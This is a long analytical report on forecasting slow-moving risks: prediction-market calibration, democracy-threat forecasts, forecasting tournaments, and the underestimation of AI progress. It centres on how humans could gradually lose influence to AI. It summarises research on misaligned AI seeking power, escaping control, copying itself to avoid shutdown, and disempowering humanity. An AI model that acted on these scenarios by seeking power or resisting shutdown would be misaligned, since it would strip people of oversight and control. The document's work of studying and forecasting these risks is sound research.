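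Newer data come from Kalshi, a regulated American exchange, and Polymarket, which runs on a blockchain. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, analysed 292 million trades on the two exchanges and estimated how prices relate to outcomes. Leaving out a constant term, the relationship is

true odds = (odds implied by the price)^k

Prices are accurate when k is 1 and too close to 50 cents when k is above 1. On Kalshi, k averaged 0.99 in the last hour before a contract closed and 1.32 when closing was more than a month away. When k is 1.32, a contract priced at 70 cents has a 75% chance of paying out, and one priced at 8 cents has about a 4% chance.

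| Value of k on Kalshi | 1–2 days ahead | 2–7 days | 1 week to 1 month | Over 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.52 | 1.83 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.08 | 1.04 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| Crypto | 1.21 | 1.12 | 1.09 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 0.82 | 1.07 | 1.42 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.97 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 0.84 | 1.07 | 1.11 | 0.96 |

Sports prices fit the locked-up money theory fairly well, since they were accurate a few days ahead and much too close to 50 cents more than a month ahead. The theory doesn't fit political prices, which were already far off less than a week before the outcome, when tying up money costs almost nothing. Le suggests that committed partisans bet heavily on both sides and keep the price near the middle. Political prices on Polymarket were also too close to 50 cents, though less so, with an average k of 1.31.

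Neither study tested anything close to a ten-year contract. The longest market in Page and Clemen's data ran for 649 days, and Le put everything more than a month away into a single group. The predictions about ten-year prices therefore rest mainly on the theory.

### Forecasting threats to American democracy

Metaculus users don't stake money on their forecasts, so long-term questions don't tie up their funds. Since December 2025, they have competed for $10,000 in prizes by forecasting 39 possible events for the U.S. Democracy Threat Index, which Metaculus runs with Bright Line Watch. Each question asks whether an event will happen in 2025–26 or in 2027–28, and the index is the average of the 39 probabilities (Metaculus, 2025). The index therefore gives a recently retired admiral's campaign for Congress the same weight as the suspension of habeas corpus, the right to challenge one's detention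 in court.

By July 2026, 11 of the 37 events that Bright Line Watch counted for 2025–26 had happened. Four had happened before the tournament began. The other seven were the five that forecasters had considered most likely and two that they had given chances of 13% and 7%.

In both of these surprises, the forecasters had overlooked something that had already happened. They gave a 7% chance that a senior military leader would join a campaign or take a civilian executive post, but a former vice admiral, Nancy Lacore, had filed in January to run for the House. They gave a 13% chance that a company would get a government contract worth over $100 million after giving money to a group linked to the president. AI forecasting systems pointed out the evidence in both cases, and Metaculus then settled the questions. If forecasters can miss a congressional campaign, they could easily miss a diffuse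 harm in which no single event stands out.

The 11 events can't show whether the forecasts were too low. A question can resolve as yes at any time but usually can't resolve as no until the end of 2026, so the early results are almost all events that happened. The probabilities for 2025–26 also fell during 2026, mostly because less time remained. With a constant hazard rate, a 30% chance over twelve months becomes a 16% chance over the last six. After adjusting for this, Bright Line Watch found that most forecasts had hardly changed since January.

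Experts, Metaculus users and AI systems sometimes gave very different forecasts. In September 2025, Bright Line Watch compared them after correcting the experts' forecasts for their past pessimism. The experts gave a 53% chance that the government would try to revoke a naturalised citizen's citizenship for something they did after becoming a citizen. Metaculus users gave 60%, and the AI system Mantic gave 18%. For the imprisonment of an American citizen abroad, they gave 41%, 23% and 7% respectively. By July 2026, the government had tried to revoke someone's citizenship on these grounds, but the imprisonment of a citizen abroad was not among the 11 events that had happened. Mantic's explanations relied heavily on how rarely similar events had happened before, which is a poor guide if a government has started to behave differently.

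The AI systems weren't always the most optimistic. In July 2026, they gave a 26% to 42% chance that at least two losing candidates in competitive races for governor or senator would refuse to concede after the midterms. The corrected expert forecast was 14% and the Metaculus forecast 17%.

The correlation between Metaculus users' forecasts and those of AI systems was 0.88 for 2027–28 but only 0.30 for 2025–26, where they often disagreed about whether past events already met the resolution criteria. The agreement about 2027–28 is weak evidence of accuracy, because both mostly expected recent patterns to continue.

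### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament covered a wider range of slow risks. From June to October 2022, 89 experts and 80 *superforecasters* (people who had ranked among the most accurate in short-range forecasting tournaments) made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes how the forecasters did.

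AI surprised the forecasters most. The table shows the probability they gave to the actual outcomes on three AI benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The benchmarks test competition mathematics, academic knowledge and understanding of long texts. At the Olympiad, AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
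| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A low probability isn't always a mistake, because a forecaster who is sensibly unsure may spread a forecast over many possible scores. But here AI did better than the forecasters expected all four times. The four errors share a cause, rapid progress in language models, so they aren't independent. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports a similar result from an earlier experiment by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, in which both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks between 2021 and 2023. Machine learning researchers' forecasts improved by the second year, but superforecasters still expected too little progress.

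The tournament's forecasters underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so they were more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public.

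### Why a forecast of no change is hard to beat

Individual forecasters in the tournament failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that current trends would continue. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's and may have slightly beaten the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or slow variables that kept following their trends.

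Suppose a measure stands at 100 and rises by 1 point a year. After three years it is 103, so the no-change rule misses by 3 and the trend rule is exactly right. A forecaster who studies the subject carefully but typically misses by 5 does worse than both. Each adjustment the forecaster makes adds some error, and when the measure moves so little, adjustments can't improve the forecast much.

Now suppose the yearly rise doubles each time. After last year's rise of 1 point, the measure rises by 2, 4 and 8 points, reaching 114. The no-change rule now misses by 14 points and the trend rule by 11, while the careful forecaster misses by only 5. But if only one question in ten is like this and the rest are like the first example, the no-change rule still has a smaller average error than the careful forecaster, at 4.1 points against 5. It can therefore score better over a whole tournament despite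 a much larger error on the one question where something important changed.

Forecasters also have to decide whether a recent change will last. In July 2026, when Bright Line Watch's experts rated American democracy at 60, Metaculus users expected a rating of 51 by the end of the year, and two AI systems expected 56. A no-change forecast would have been 60. Predicting no change in April 2025, when the rating was 53, would have been only 1 point off that September. The same prediction just before the steep fall of early 2025 would have been 12 points off within three months.

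### AI progress since 2025

AI progress has accelerated, which neither simple rule predicts. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, while the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic.

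Todd took part in a Forecasting Research Institute panel in August 2025 and was more optimistic about AI progress than most of its members. Todd expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, Todd expected 23% by the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% a year earlier. Most forecasters thought that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to complete tasks that take a skilled person three hours, with an 80% success rate, but it could do so by April.

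Forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue as well as test results. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies reached $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario known for its very fast pace, projected that the largest AI company would earn $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. *AI 2027*'s own later assessment is that events overall have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario.

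The largest error was about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the $1 million Millennium Problems. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to a Millennium Problem. Todd had given a 7% chance that AI would solve one by the end of 2027.

Todd gives two reasons for underestimating progress. First, progress had sped up in 2024, but in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. That is reasonable under uncertainty, but the forecast will be too low if the new trend continues. Second, Todd failed to appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is comparable to a rise from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%. If a score doubles from 2% to 4%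 in a year, adding 2 points a year gives 10% three years later, while continued doubling gives 32%. This second mistake resembles the exponential growth bias that psychologists find in the laboratory, although no benchmark score can keep doubling for long.

Todd chose which forecasts to examine, and most of them depend on the same acceleration, so they can't show how often forecasters underestimate technology in general. Some of the forecasts were also accurate or too high. Todd's own revenue forecast for the end of 2026, $225 billion, may prove too optimistic. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now. So far, people have underestimated what AI can do but not its effect on the wider economy. However, a forecast of no economic change would look accurate until AI began to transform the economy.

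AI forecasters make the same mistake about AI, even though they are now about as good as the best people on ordinary questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, well within chance, compared with about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. AI systems also held half of the top ten places in a Metaculus competition in August (de Neufville 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). Yet in the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026). Alexander adds that some experts don't think AI is a special problem for forecasting.

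### Forecasts of AI risk to 2100

In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions had almost no correlation with how dangerous they thought AI or other threats were. The results therefore did not point to a shared view among the most accurate forecasters, which would have given us some reason to trust them on long-term risks. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because 38 questions measure skill imprecisely, which makes any real correlation harder to detect.

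The tournament asked about two kinds of AI disaster. In a catastrophe, AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. In an extinction, it leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive. These were the median forecasts:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
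| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' medians imply a yearly risk of catastrophe of about 0.24% between 2030 and 2050 and 0.15% after that. They may have thought the most dangerous period would come before 2050. They may also have raised their forecasts too little for the longer period, as most people did in the 25-year study of nuclear weapons and borders.

Forecasts for 2100 can't be checked until then, so the organisers rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of the risk. For example, the top fifth of superforecasters put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 0.088%. But Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, points out that superforecasters' advantage came from predicting each other, and that many of them may know each other's views from earlier discussions. This method also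 rewards people for sharing an error that their whole group makes.

Underestimating AI progress could have made the risk estimates too low. In a survey after the tournament, participants re-estimated the risk assuming that by 2070 cheap AI could fully replace human labour or had changed the world just as profoundly. The superforecasters who answered raised their median estimate for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. Even assuming such powerful AI, superforecasters saw half as much risk as experts did without that assumption. The disagreement must therefore be largely about what advanced AI would do, which faster progress on benchmarks doesn't settle.

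More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The catastrophe and extinction questions will remain open much longer. Both require mass deaths, so their probabilities leave out any future in which people survive but gradually lose influence to AI.

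## What surveys and market prices say about AI-driven disempowerment

Few surveys ask directly whether people will gradually lose influence to AI. Most published forecasts concern deaths, financial damage or AI systems that deliberately seize power. Some economists use long-term interest rates to judge whether investors expect AI to transform the world, but those rates might not reveal a slow loss of influence.

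### How people could lose influence gradually

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve people's interests partly because they depend on them. Voters and consumers influence these systems deliberately, but people also have influence because employers need workers and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does this work instead, people lose that second kind of influence, and strikes, boycotts and votes lose much of their force too. This can happen just because companies, officials and individuals keep choosing whatever works best for them, even if no AI system seeks power.

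For over a century, about 60% of US GDP has gone to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. People can buy things mainly because they earn wages, so if AI replaces workers, they also lose influence as consumers. Competition would also push companies to hand decisions over to AI, since a firm that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't. People may also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which would make them easier to replace.

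Workers could lose influence while getting richer. If the economy grew tenfold while labour's share of income fell from 60% to 12%, total pay would still double. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, for example because AI businesses outbid them for land and energy. Their paper illustrates this with a simplified model in which wages rise at first and then collapse before AI can do every task. In that model, forecasts that extended the wage trend would be accurate for years and then badly wrong.

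Culture has depended on people too. An ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited the harm it could do. AI systems that write, recommend and consume content could keep such an ideology going without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give a mild early example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes took on a volatile personality called Sydney. Users posted the conversations online, these became training data for later models, and even other companies' models could then adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting.

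Governments need citizens to pay taxes, run offices and serve in the police and army. Officials and soldiers can refuse orders. Governments funded mainly by oil need taxpayers less and can more easily ignore them. A government that taxed AI companies and used AI for surveillance and policing would need its citizens even less. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI to draft laws and interpret existing ones.

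One of these systems may not be able to correct another. For example, if the state redistributed the profits from AI, it could solve an economic problem but weaken citizens' political influence, because they would rely on payments from a government that no longer needed their taxes. Companies can also spend their profits from automation on lobbying against rules that would limit it. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect losses in one area to cause losses in the others. They think the result could be irreversible and might even end in extinction.

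### Would people push back?

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes a related path that ends more abruptly. In her "accumulative" account, AI causes many lesser harms, including manipulation, security threats, surveillance, economic disruption and rights violations. Together they weaken society until a triggering event leads to irreversible collapse. A question about sudden catastrophes could therefore capture the end of her scenario, but it might completely miss the one that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

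In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises both accounts for leaving out opposition. They describe how AI could weaken human influence, but every feedback loop in them makes the problem worse. Jedlička expects people to interpret what is happening to them, organise and resist, which could slow, reverse or suddenly change the process. Even the expectation of powerful AI could cause upheaval, just as depositors who expect a bank to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money. Jedlička calls such upheaval a "social singularity".

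In their 2025 paper, Kulveit and colleagues partly answer the objection that people would notice the danger and coordinate to stop it. They argue that competitors would displace those who resist. For example, a country that limited AI to protect its citizens' influence might fall behind countries that did not. They don't treat the outcome as inevitable, because they think people can still intervene, but they don't estimate how strongly people would resist.

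The disagreement is largely about whether people would resist while they still could. If the first large job losses created a strong political movement, it might win rules that slowed further losses. But if AI had already weakened unions, newspapers and elections by the time most people objected, they would achieve less. Forecasters who ignore resistance will be too pessimistic, as Bright Line Watch's experts may have been about American democracy, but those who assume people will always be able to resist may be too optimistic.

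### What the expert panel forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The table shows some of the experts' answers from three 2026 surveys, reported in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. The last column shows what a slow loss of influence would have to cause to change the answer.

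| Question | Experts' answer | Effect needed to change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI cause a catastrophe by 2100 that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years? | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid (medians) | Mass deaths within five years |
| Will an AI-driven event kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050? | 62% (median) | One large accident or attack |
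| How many of the ten largest economies will be authoritarian in 2040? | About two, but if AI progress is rapid, a roughly 25% chance of four or more (medians) | A country crossing the line into authoritarianism |
| Will AI make people in the US better or worse at making difficult decisions over the next 20 years? | 58.3% of experts said better | People making worse decisions |
| How will people worldwide rate their lives in 2040, from 0 to 10? | About 5.5 to 5.6, compared with 5.44 in 2025 (medians) | People becoming less satisfied |

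The first two questions require sudden events. Superforecasters put the chance of an event that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion at 70%, and the public put it at 35%. Forecasters most often expected it to come from a cyberattack or an AI error in critical infrastructure. Such an event might not reduce human influence, and could increase it by prompting new rules. Some forecasters argued that AI might never kill 10% of humanity because smaller disasters would lead governments to act first. That argument is much weaker for a gradual loss of influence, which may never produce a disaster that alarms anyone.

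The forecasts for mass deaths also depend heavily on how fast AI improves. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Experts put the chance of catastrophe by 2050 at 1% in the slow scenario and 5% in the rapid one. Weighting the two scenarios equally, and ignoring anything in between, gives 3% by 2050 and 6% by 2100.

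It is less clear how likely the experts thought rapid progress was. According to a discussion of *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the institute first presented a figure of 23% as a probability and later corrected this. The experts had predicted what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario came closest to reality, and their average answer was 23%. An expert who was certain that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario would give the same answer as one who saw a 23% chance that everyone would.

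The question about authoritarianism is closer to the hypothesis of gradual disempowerment. Forecasters who expected more authoritarian states argued that rapid AI progress would strengthen surveillance, censorship and repression. But a state counts as authoritarian only if it scores 4 or below on the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 10, so a country could fall from 8 to 5 without changing the count. The index might also miss a country where elections continued but AI systems made most of the decisions.

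Experts were much more optimistic than the public about people's decisions. Among the public, 36.9% expected people to make better decisions and 39% expected them to make worse ones. These answers don't show whether people will keep control, because someone who always follows good advice from an AI system may decide better than before and still have less influence over what happens. The life satisfaction forecasts in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress* have a similar problem, because people could be content while losing influence. Forecasters also noted that life satisfaction had barely changed through the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic, so it would probably not change much in the early stages of disempowerment either.

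### Surveys that ask about control and power

Elon University's *The Future of Human Agency* reports on a 2022 survey in which experts were split on whether, by 2035, the designers of AI-powered systems would let people "easily be in control" of most decisions in their lives that involve technology. *The Future of Being Human* (Anderson and Rainie, 2025) reports on a later Elon survey, in which many experts worried about people's ability to act independently, while some hoped that AI would improve decision-making. These answers fit the idea that people could make better decisions while having less control, but they aren't probabilities that can be scored for accuracy.

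In a newer survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts for probabilities over three rounds in late 2025. After each round, the experts saw each other's answers and reasons and could revise their own. One of the 24 risks was "power centralization", defined as AI concentrating power and resources among those who own or have access to powerful systems. On average, experts gave it an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030, with a confidence interval of 12% to 25%. They gave it 11% if governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions.

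These figures are much higher than LEAP's forecasts of mass deaths, partly because Saeri and colleagues defined catastrophe more broadly. More than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or a global collapse of democracy would each count, so an expert could give a high probability because of the financial losses alone. The experts also rated only the risks they knew about, and people who specialise in a risk may be unusually worried about it. A few people could gain enormous power through AI without AI itself gaining any, so the 18% isn't an estimate of the outcome Kulveit and colleagues fear.

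The scale may also understate slow harms. Saeri and colleagues warn that experts may find its thresholds easier to picture for security threats than for gradual social and economic change. Overreliance on AI, for example, ranked 20th by severity, but 8th when all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most. The gap could mean the severity scale missed something important, but many of the experts who chose overreliance did not specialise in it and may have picked it because it was easy to think of.

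In 2024, the AI researcher Andrew Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, made a much more direct and alarming forecast: a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI in a way that led to extinction, with 40 of those 50 percentage points between 2030 and 2040. This is one person's judgment, and it doesn't include futures in which people survive without much influence.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measures that could improve forecasting questions, such as AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI and the proportion of popular content created by humans. These measures could change years before anyone died or a government fell. But they might also change because AI was helping people do what they wanted, and Kulveit and colleagues say researchers still need to work out how to distinguish help from displacement.

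### Six steps to disempowerment

Another approach is to split the risk into steps. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith used six premises to estimate the chance that power-seeking AI systems would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. In 2023, superforecasters from the company Good Judgment gave their own probability for each premise, assuming the earlier premises were true.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
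|---|---|---|
| People can build sufficiently advanced AI by 2070 | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 90% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still seem attractive | 40% | 58% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and do great damage | 65% | 25% |
| They permanently disempower humanity | 40% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
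| Product of all six | 5% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises, whose probabilities multiply to 42% for them and 21% for Carlsmith. They were much less worried about the later premises. The largest disagreement was about disempowerment, to which they gave 5% and Carlsmith gave 40%. Using Carlsmith's figure for that premise alone would raise the product of all the superforecasters' probabilities from 0.2% to 1.7%.

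The superforecasters put the chance that all six premises were true at 1%, five times the product of their estimates for the individual premises. One possible reason is that multiplying group averages can mislead when forecasters disagree. Suppose one forecaster gives two premises a 10% chance each and another gives both 90%. Each premise averages 50%, so the product of the averages is 25%, but the forecasters' own products are 1% and 81%, which average 41%. People may also express some doubt about every premise out of habit, which makes the product of a long list very small.

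When asked a different question, the superforecasters gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070 and, if it arrived by then, a 6% chance that it would escape control and cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Together these imply a risk of about 2.4%. This question covers a longer period, so the result doesn't contradict their other answers, but quoting only the 0.2% would make the superforecasters seem much less concerned than they were.

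None of these figures estimates the chance of gradual disempowerment. The 5% applies only after misaligned systems have sought power and done great damage. A superforecaster might expect people to stop such systems after a visible disaster, but still think people could slowly hand control to systems that do what they are told. The last premise also concerns how bad disempowerment would be, not whether it would happen. Without it, the superforecasters' product would be 0.5% instead of 0.2%.

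Carlsmith did not move far towards the superforecasters' views. Carlsmith had not found their written arguments very persuasive and was unsure how much to defer to people whose accuracy on long-range questions was less proven.

### Agreement about the next thousand years

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, tried to find out why forecasters disagree so much. In April and May 2023, they brought together 11 sceptics of AI risk, including nine superforecasters, and 11 concerned experts. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned expert spent 31. They read, made forecasts and debated for eight weeks, but hardly changed their minds. The sceptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

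| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI causes severe harm within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| AI exceeds human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The first two rows describe different outcomes as well as different periods, so these answers only partly support the idea that the sceptics expected much the same harm as the concerned group, but later. An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy of less than $1 trillion a year. The thousand-year question also counted misaligned AI halving the human population, or AI reducing average well-being below 4 out of 10. Some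 of the increase from 0.12% to 30% must come from this longer list of harms.

We can estimate how much by assuming that the sceptics' yearly risk was constant. A 30% risk over 1,000 years then implies about 2.7% by 2100, more than 20 times their forecast of an existential catastrophe by that date. On that assumption, most of the risk they saw this century was of harm that did not meet the stricter definition. If they expected the risk to rise over time, the 2.7% is too high. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the sceptics spread their probabilities "more evenly" over the thousand years than the concerned group did, but we can't tell from that whether their yearly risk was constant.

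The question about displacement comes closest to asking about a loss of human influence. Participants gave the year, if any, by which they would agree that AI had "displaced humans as the primary force that determines what happens in the future". To count, AI also had to be at least as powerful relative to humans as humans were relative to other species in 2023. Rosenberg and colleagues note that participants would not necessarily see this displacement as bad. The date a participant gave also does not show whether they expected people to lose influence gradually or all at once.

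The sceptics expected AI to surpass humans at most cognitive work this century but not to displace them for about another 350 years. Some thought that many niche tasks would still need people, or that AI would also need strong physical abilities. The sceptics also tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which made rapid extinction seem unlikely. That assumption is a good reason to doubt a sudden takeover but not a gradual loss of influence.

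Little of this disagreement will be settled soon. One of the best test questions was whether METR, which evaluates AI systems, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The near-term economic effects of AI were not an informative test either. But the study concerned existential catastrophe by 2100, and the replacement of workers is one of the first signs we would expect of gradual disempowerment.

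The medians also don't represent experts or superforecasters in general, because Rosenberg and colleagues chose people who disagreed strongly. The concerned participants came through referrals from staff at Open Philanthropy and the effective altruism community, where worry about AI is common.

### Why interest rates might not move

Market prices could show what investors expect from AI. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish have argued that *real interest rates* (interest rates after inflation) should rise if investors expect AI to transform the world soon. People have less reason to save if they expect to become much richer or to die soon, so borrowers would have to pay more to attract lenders. In 2023, the three economists inferred from low long-term rates that investors did not expect either outcome within the next few decades.

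A standard simplified formula shows the argument:

r = ρ + γ × g + m

where r is the real interest rate, ρ measures impatience, g is the expected yearly growth in people's consumption, and m is the yearly chance of extinction. The term γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Suppose ρ is 1% and γ is 1. If people expect consumption to grow by 2% a year and see no risk of extinction, the interest rate is 3%. If they expect growth of 10%, it is 11%. If they expect growth of 2% and a 5% yearly risk of extinction, it is 8%.

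A gradual loss of control need not change any of these numbers. If people expect to lose political influence but still expect their consumption to grow by 2% a year, the interest rate stays at 3%. Influence over the future enters the formula only where it affects survival or consumption. Similarly, government bonds can remain safe investments while citizens lose their say in how the country is run.

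If AI also makes people richer while they lose influence, interest rates could rise without indicating that loss. In LEAP's survey on the benefits of AI, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050 if AI progress was rapid, compared with about 2% a year over the past two decades. If consumption grew equally fast, the formula would give an interest rate of 6%, whether or not people still controlled the economy.

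Absolute disempowerment could even push interest rates down. If people expect their consumption to shrink by 2% a year, they will want to save for the harder years ahead, and the formula gives a rate of −1%. An investor who treated only high rates as a warning of AI risk would miss this. Inequality complicates this further, because owners of AI companies may expect to get richer while most workers expect to get poorer, and the owners have much more money to lend.

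Share prices have a similar weakness. A company that replaces its workers with cheaper AI may earn higher profits, so the same change that reduces workers' influence could raise its share price. Its shareholders might lose influence too. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that owning capital is not enough to keep power when an economy changes quickly. For example, the English landed aristocracy had great wealth at the start of the industrial revolution but lost power to entrepreneurs.

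## Which distortions are likely in forecasts of AI-driven disempowerment

Neither surveys nor market prices provide a direct estimate of how likely people are to gradually lose influence to AI. The argument that forecasters underrate this risk is therefore that people have misjudged other slow risks and will probably misjudge this one too. This inference holds only if the causes of the earlier errors also affect forecasts about AI. Even then, some of those errors would make the forecasts too high.

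### Is AI like rising seas?

AI capabilities improve far faster than the sea rises, at about an eighth of an inch a year, and researchers track them closely. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) measured the length of tasks that AI can complete, and found that an exponential curve fitted the results of 12 leading models very well, while a straight line fitted them badly. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold each year.

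In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's earlier data fitted an S-shaped curve that had already passed its steepest point. The rapid growth since then counts against their claim. But METR had pointed out that the start of an S-curve looks just like exponential growth, so nobody can tell from the data when progress will level off.

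A loss of human influence might also be fairly quick. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that "gradual" means gradual compared with the usual stories of sudden takeover. The finding that stock investors overlook changes more than about five years away would have little relevance if the whole process took three years, but more if it began in the 2040s.

Human influence is much harder to measure than AI capabilities. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) found no widely accepted metrics for tracking the erosion of human influence. Measuring how much people use AI doesn't solve the problem. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that programmers who let AI write all their code have not necessarily lost any power that matters. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people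 might keep control of the things they care about even without direct control over AI systems.

Moon and Boudreaux propose measuring which groups can settle a decision. On a board with five votes, any three members can decide by majority. If AI systems held two votes, every winning group would still include a person. If they held three, they could decide everything even though people still had two votes. AI could also gain influence without any votes, by choosing which options the board sees.

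In laboratory experiments on system neglect, people reacted too little when a process was unstable and its signals were precise, and too much when it was stable and its signals were noisy. AI capabilities resemble the first case. Human influence resembles the second if it changes slowly, since the evidence about it is noisy. The same bias could lead people to underestimate AI progress and to read too much into each anecdote about someone deferring to a chatbot.

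Underestimating AI progress also doesn't show that people underestimate its social effects. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey of 8 experts and 10 superforecasters. The experts' median chance of a threefold acceleration in AI progress by 2029 was 20%, and the superforecasters' was 8%. When both groups assumed that AI could outperform human researchers on month-long projects, they nearly agreed, at 20.5% and 18%. But for all four extreme social consequences in the survey, the experts' median was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Assuming a tenfold acceleration did not close that gap. The sample was very small, but the result suggests that someone can be wrong about AI progress without being wrong about its effects, or the reverse.

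The Good Judgment superforecasters gave artificial general intelligence a 40% chance of arriving by 2070, and their answers implied a 2.4% risk that it would escape control and cause an existential catastrophe. If they had been certain it would arrive by then, the implied risk would have been 6%. Underestimating AI progress could therefore have made their risk estimate too low by a factor of 2.5 at most, unless faster progress also makes a catastrophe more likely by leaving people less time to prepare.

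### Questions that demand an event

Most published forecasts about AI risk, like those in the LEAP surveys, concern events that someone could put a date on. The METR pilot was meant to cover broad changes to society, but it too used sudden events as indicators, such as a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 and a doubling or halving of world energy consumption within a year. People could lose most of their influence without any of these events happening.

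The forecasts may still be accurate for the questions asked, but readers are mistaken if they treat them as estimates of the total risk from AI. Suppose, hypothetically, that there is a 3% chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity and a separate 7% chance that people permanently lose influence without mass deaths. A perfect forecaster would answer 3% to the usual question, which covers only mass deaths, but the chance of either outcome would be 10%.

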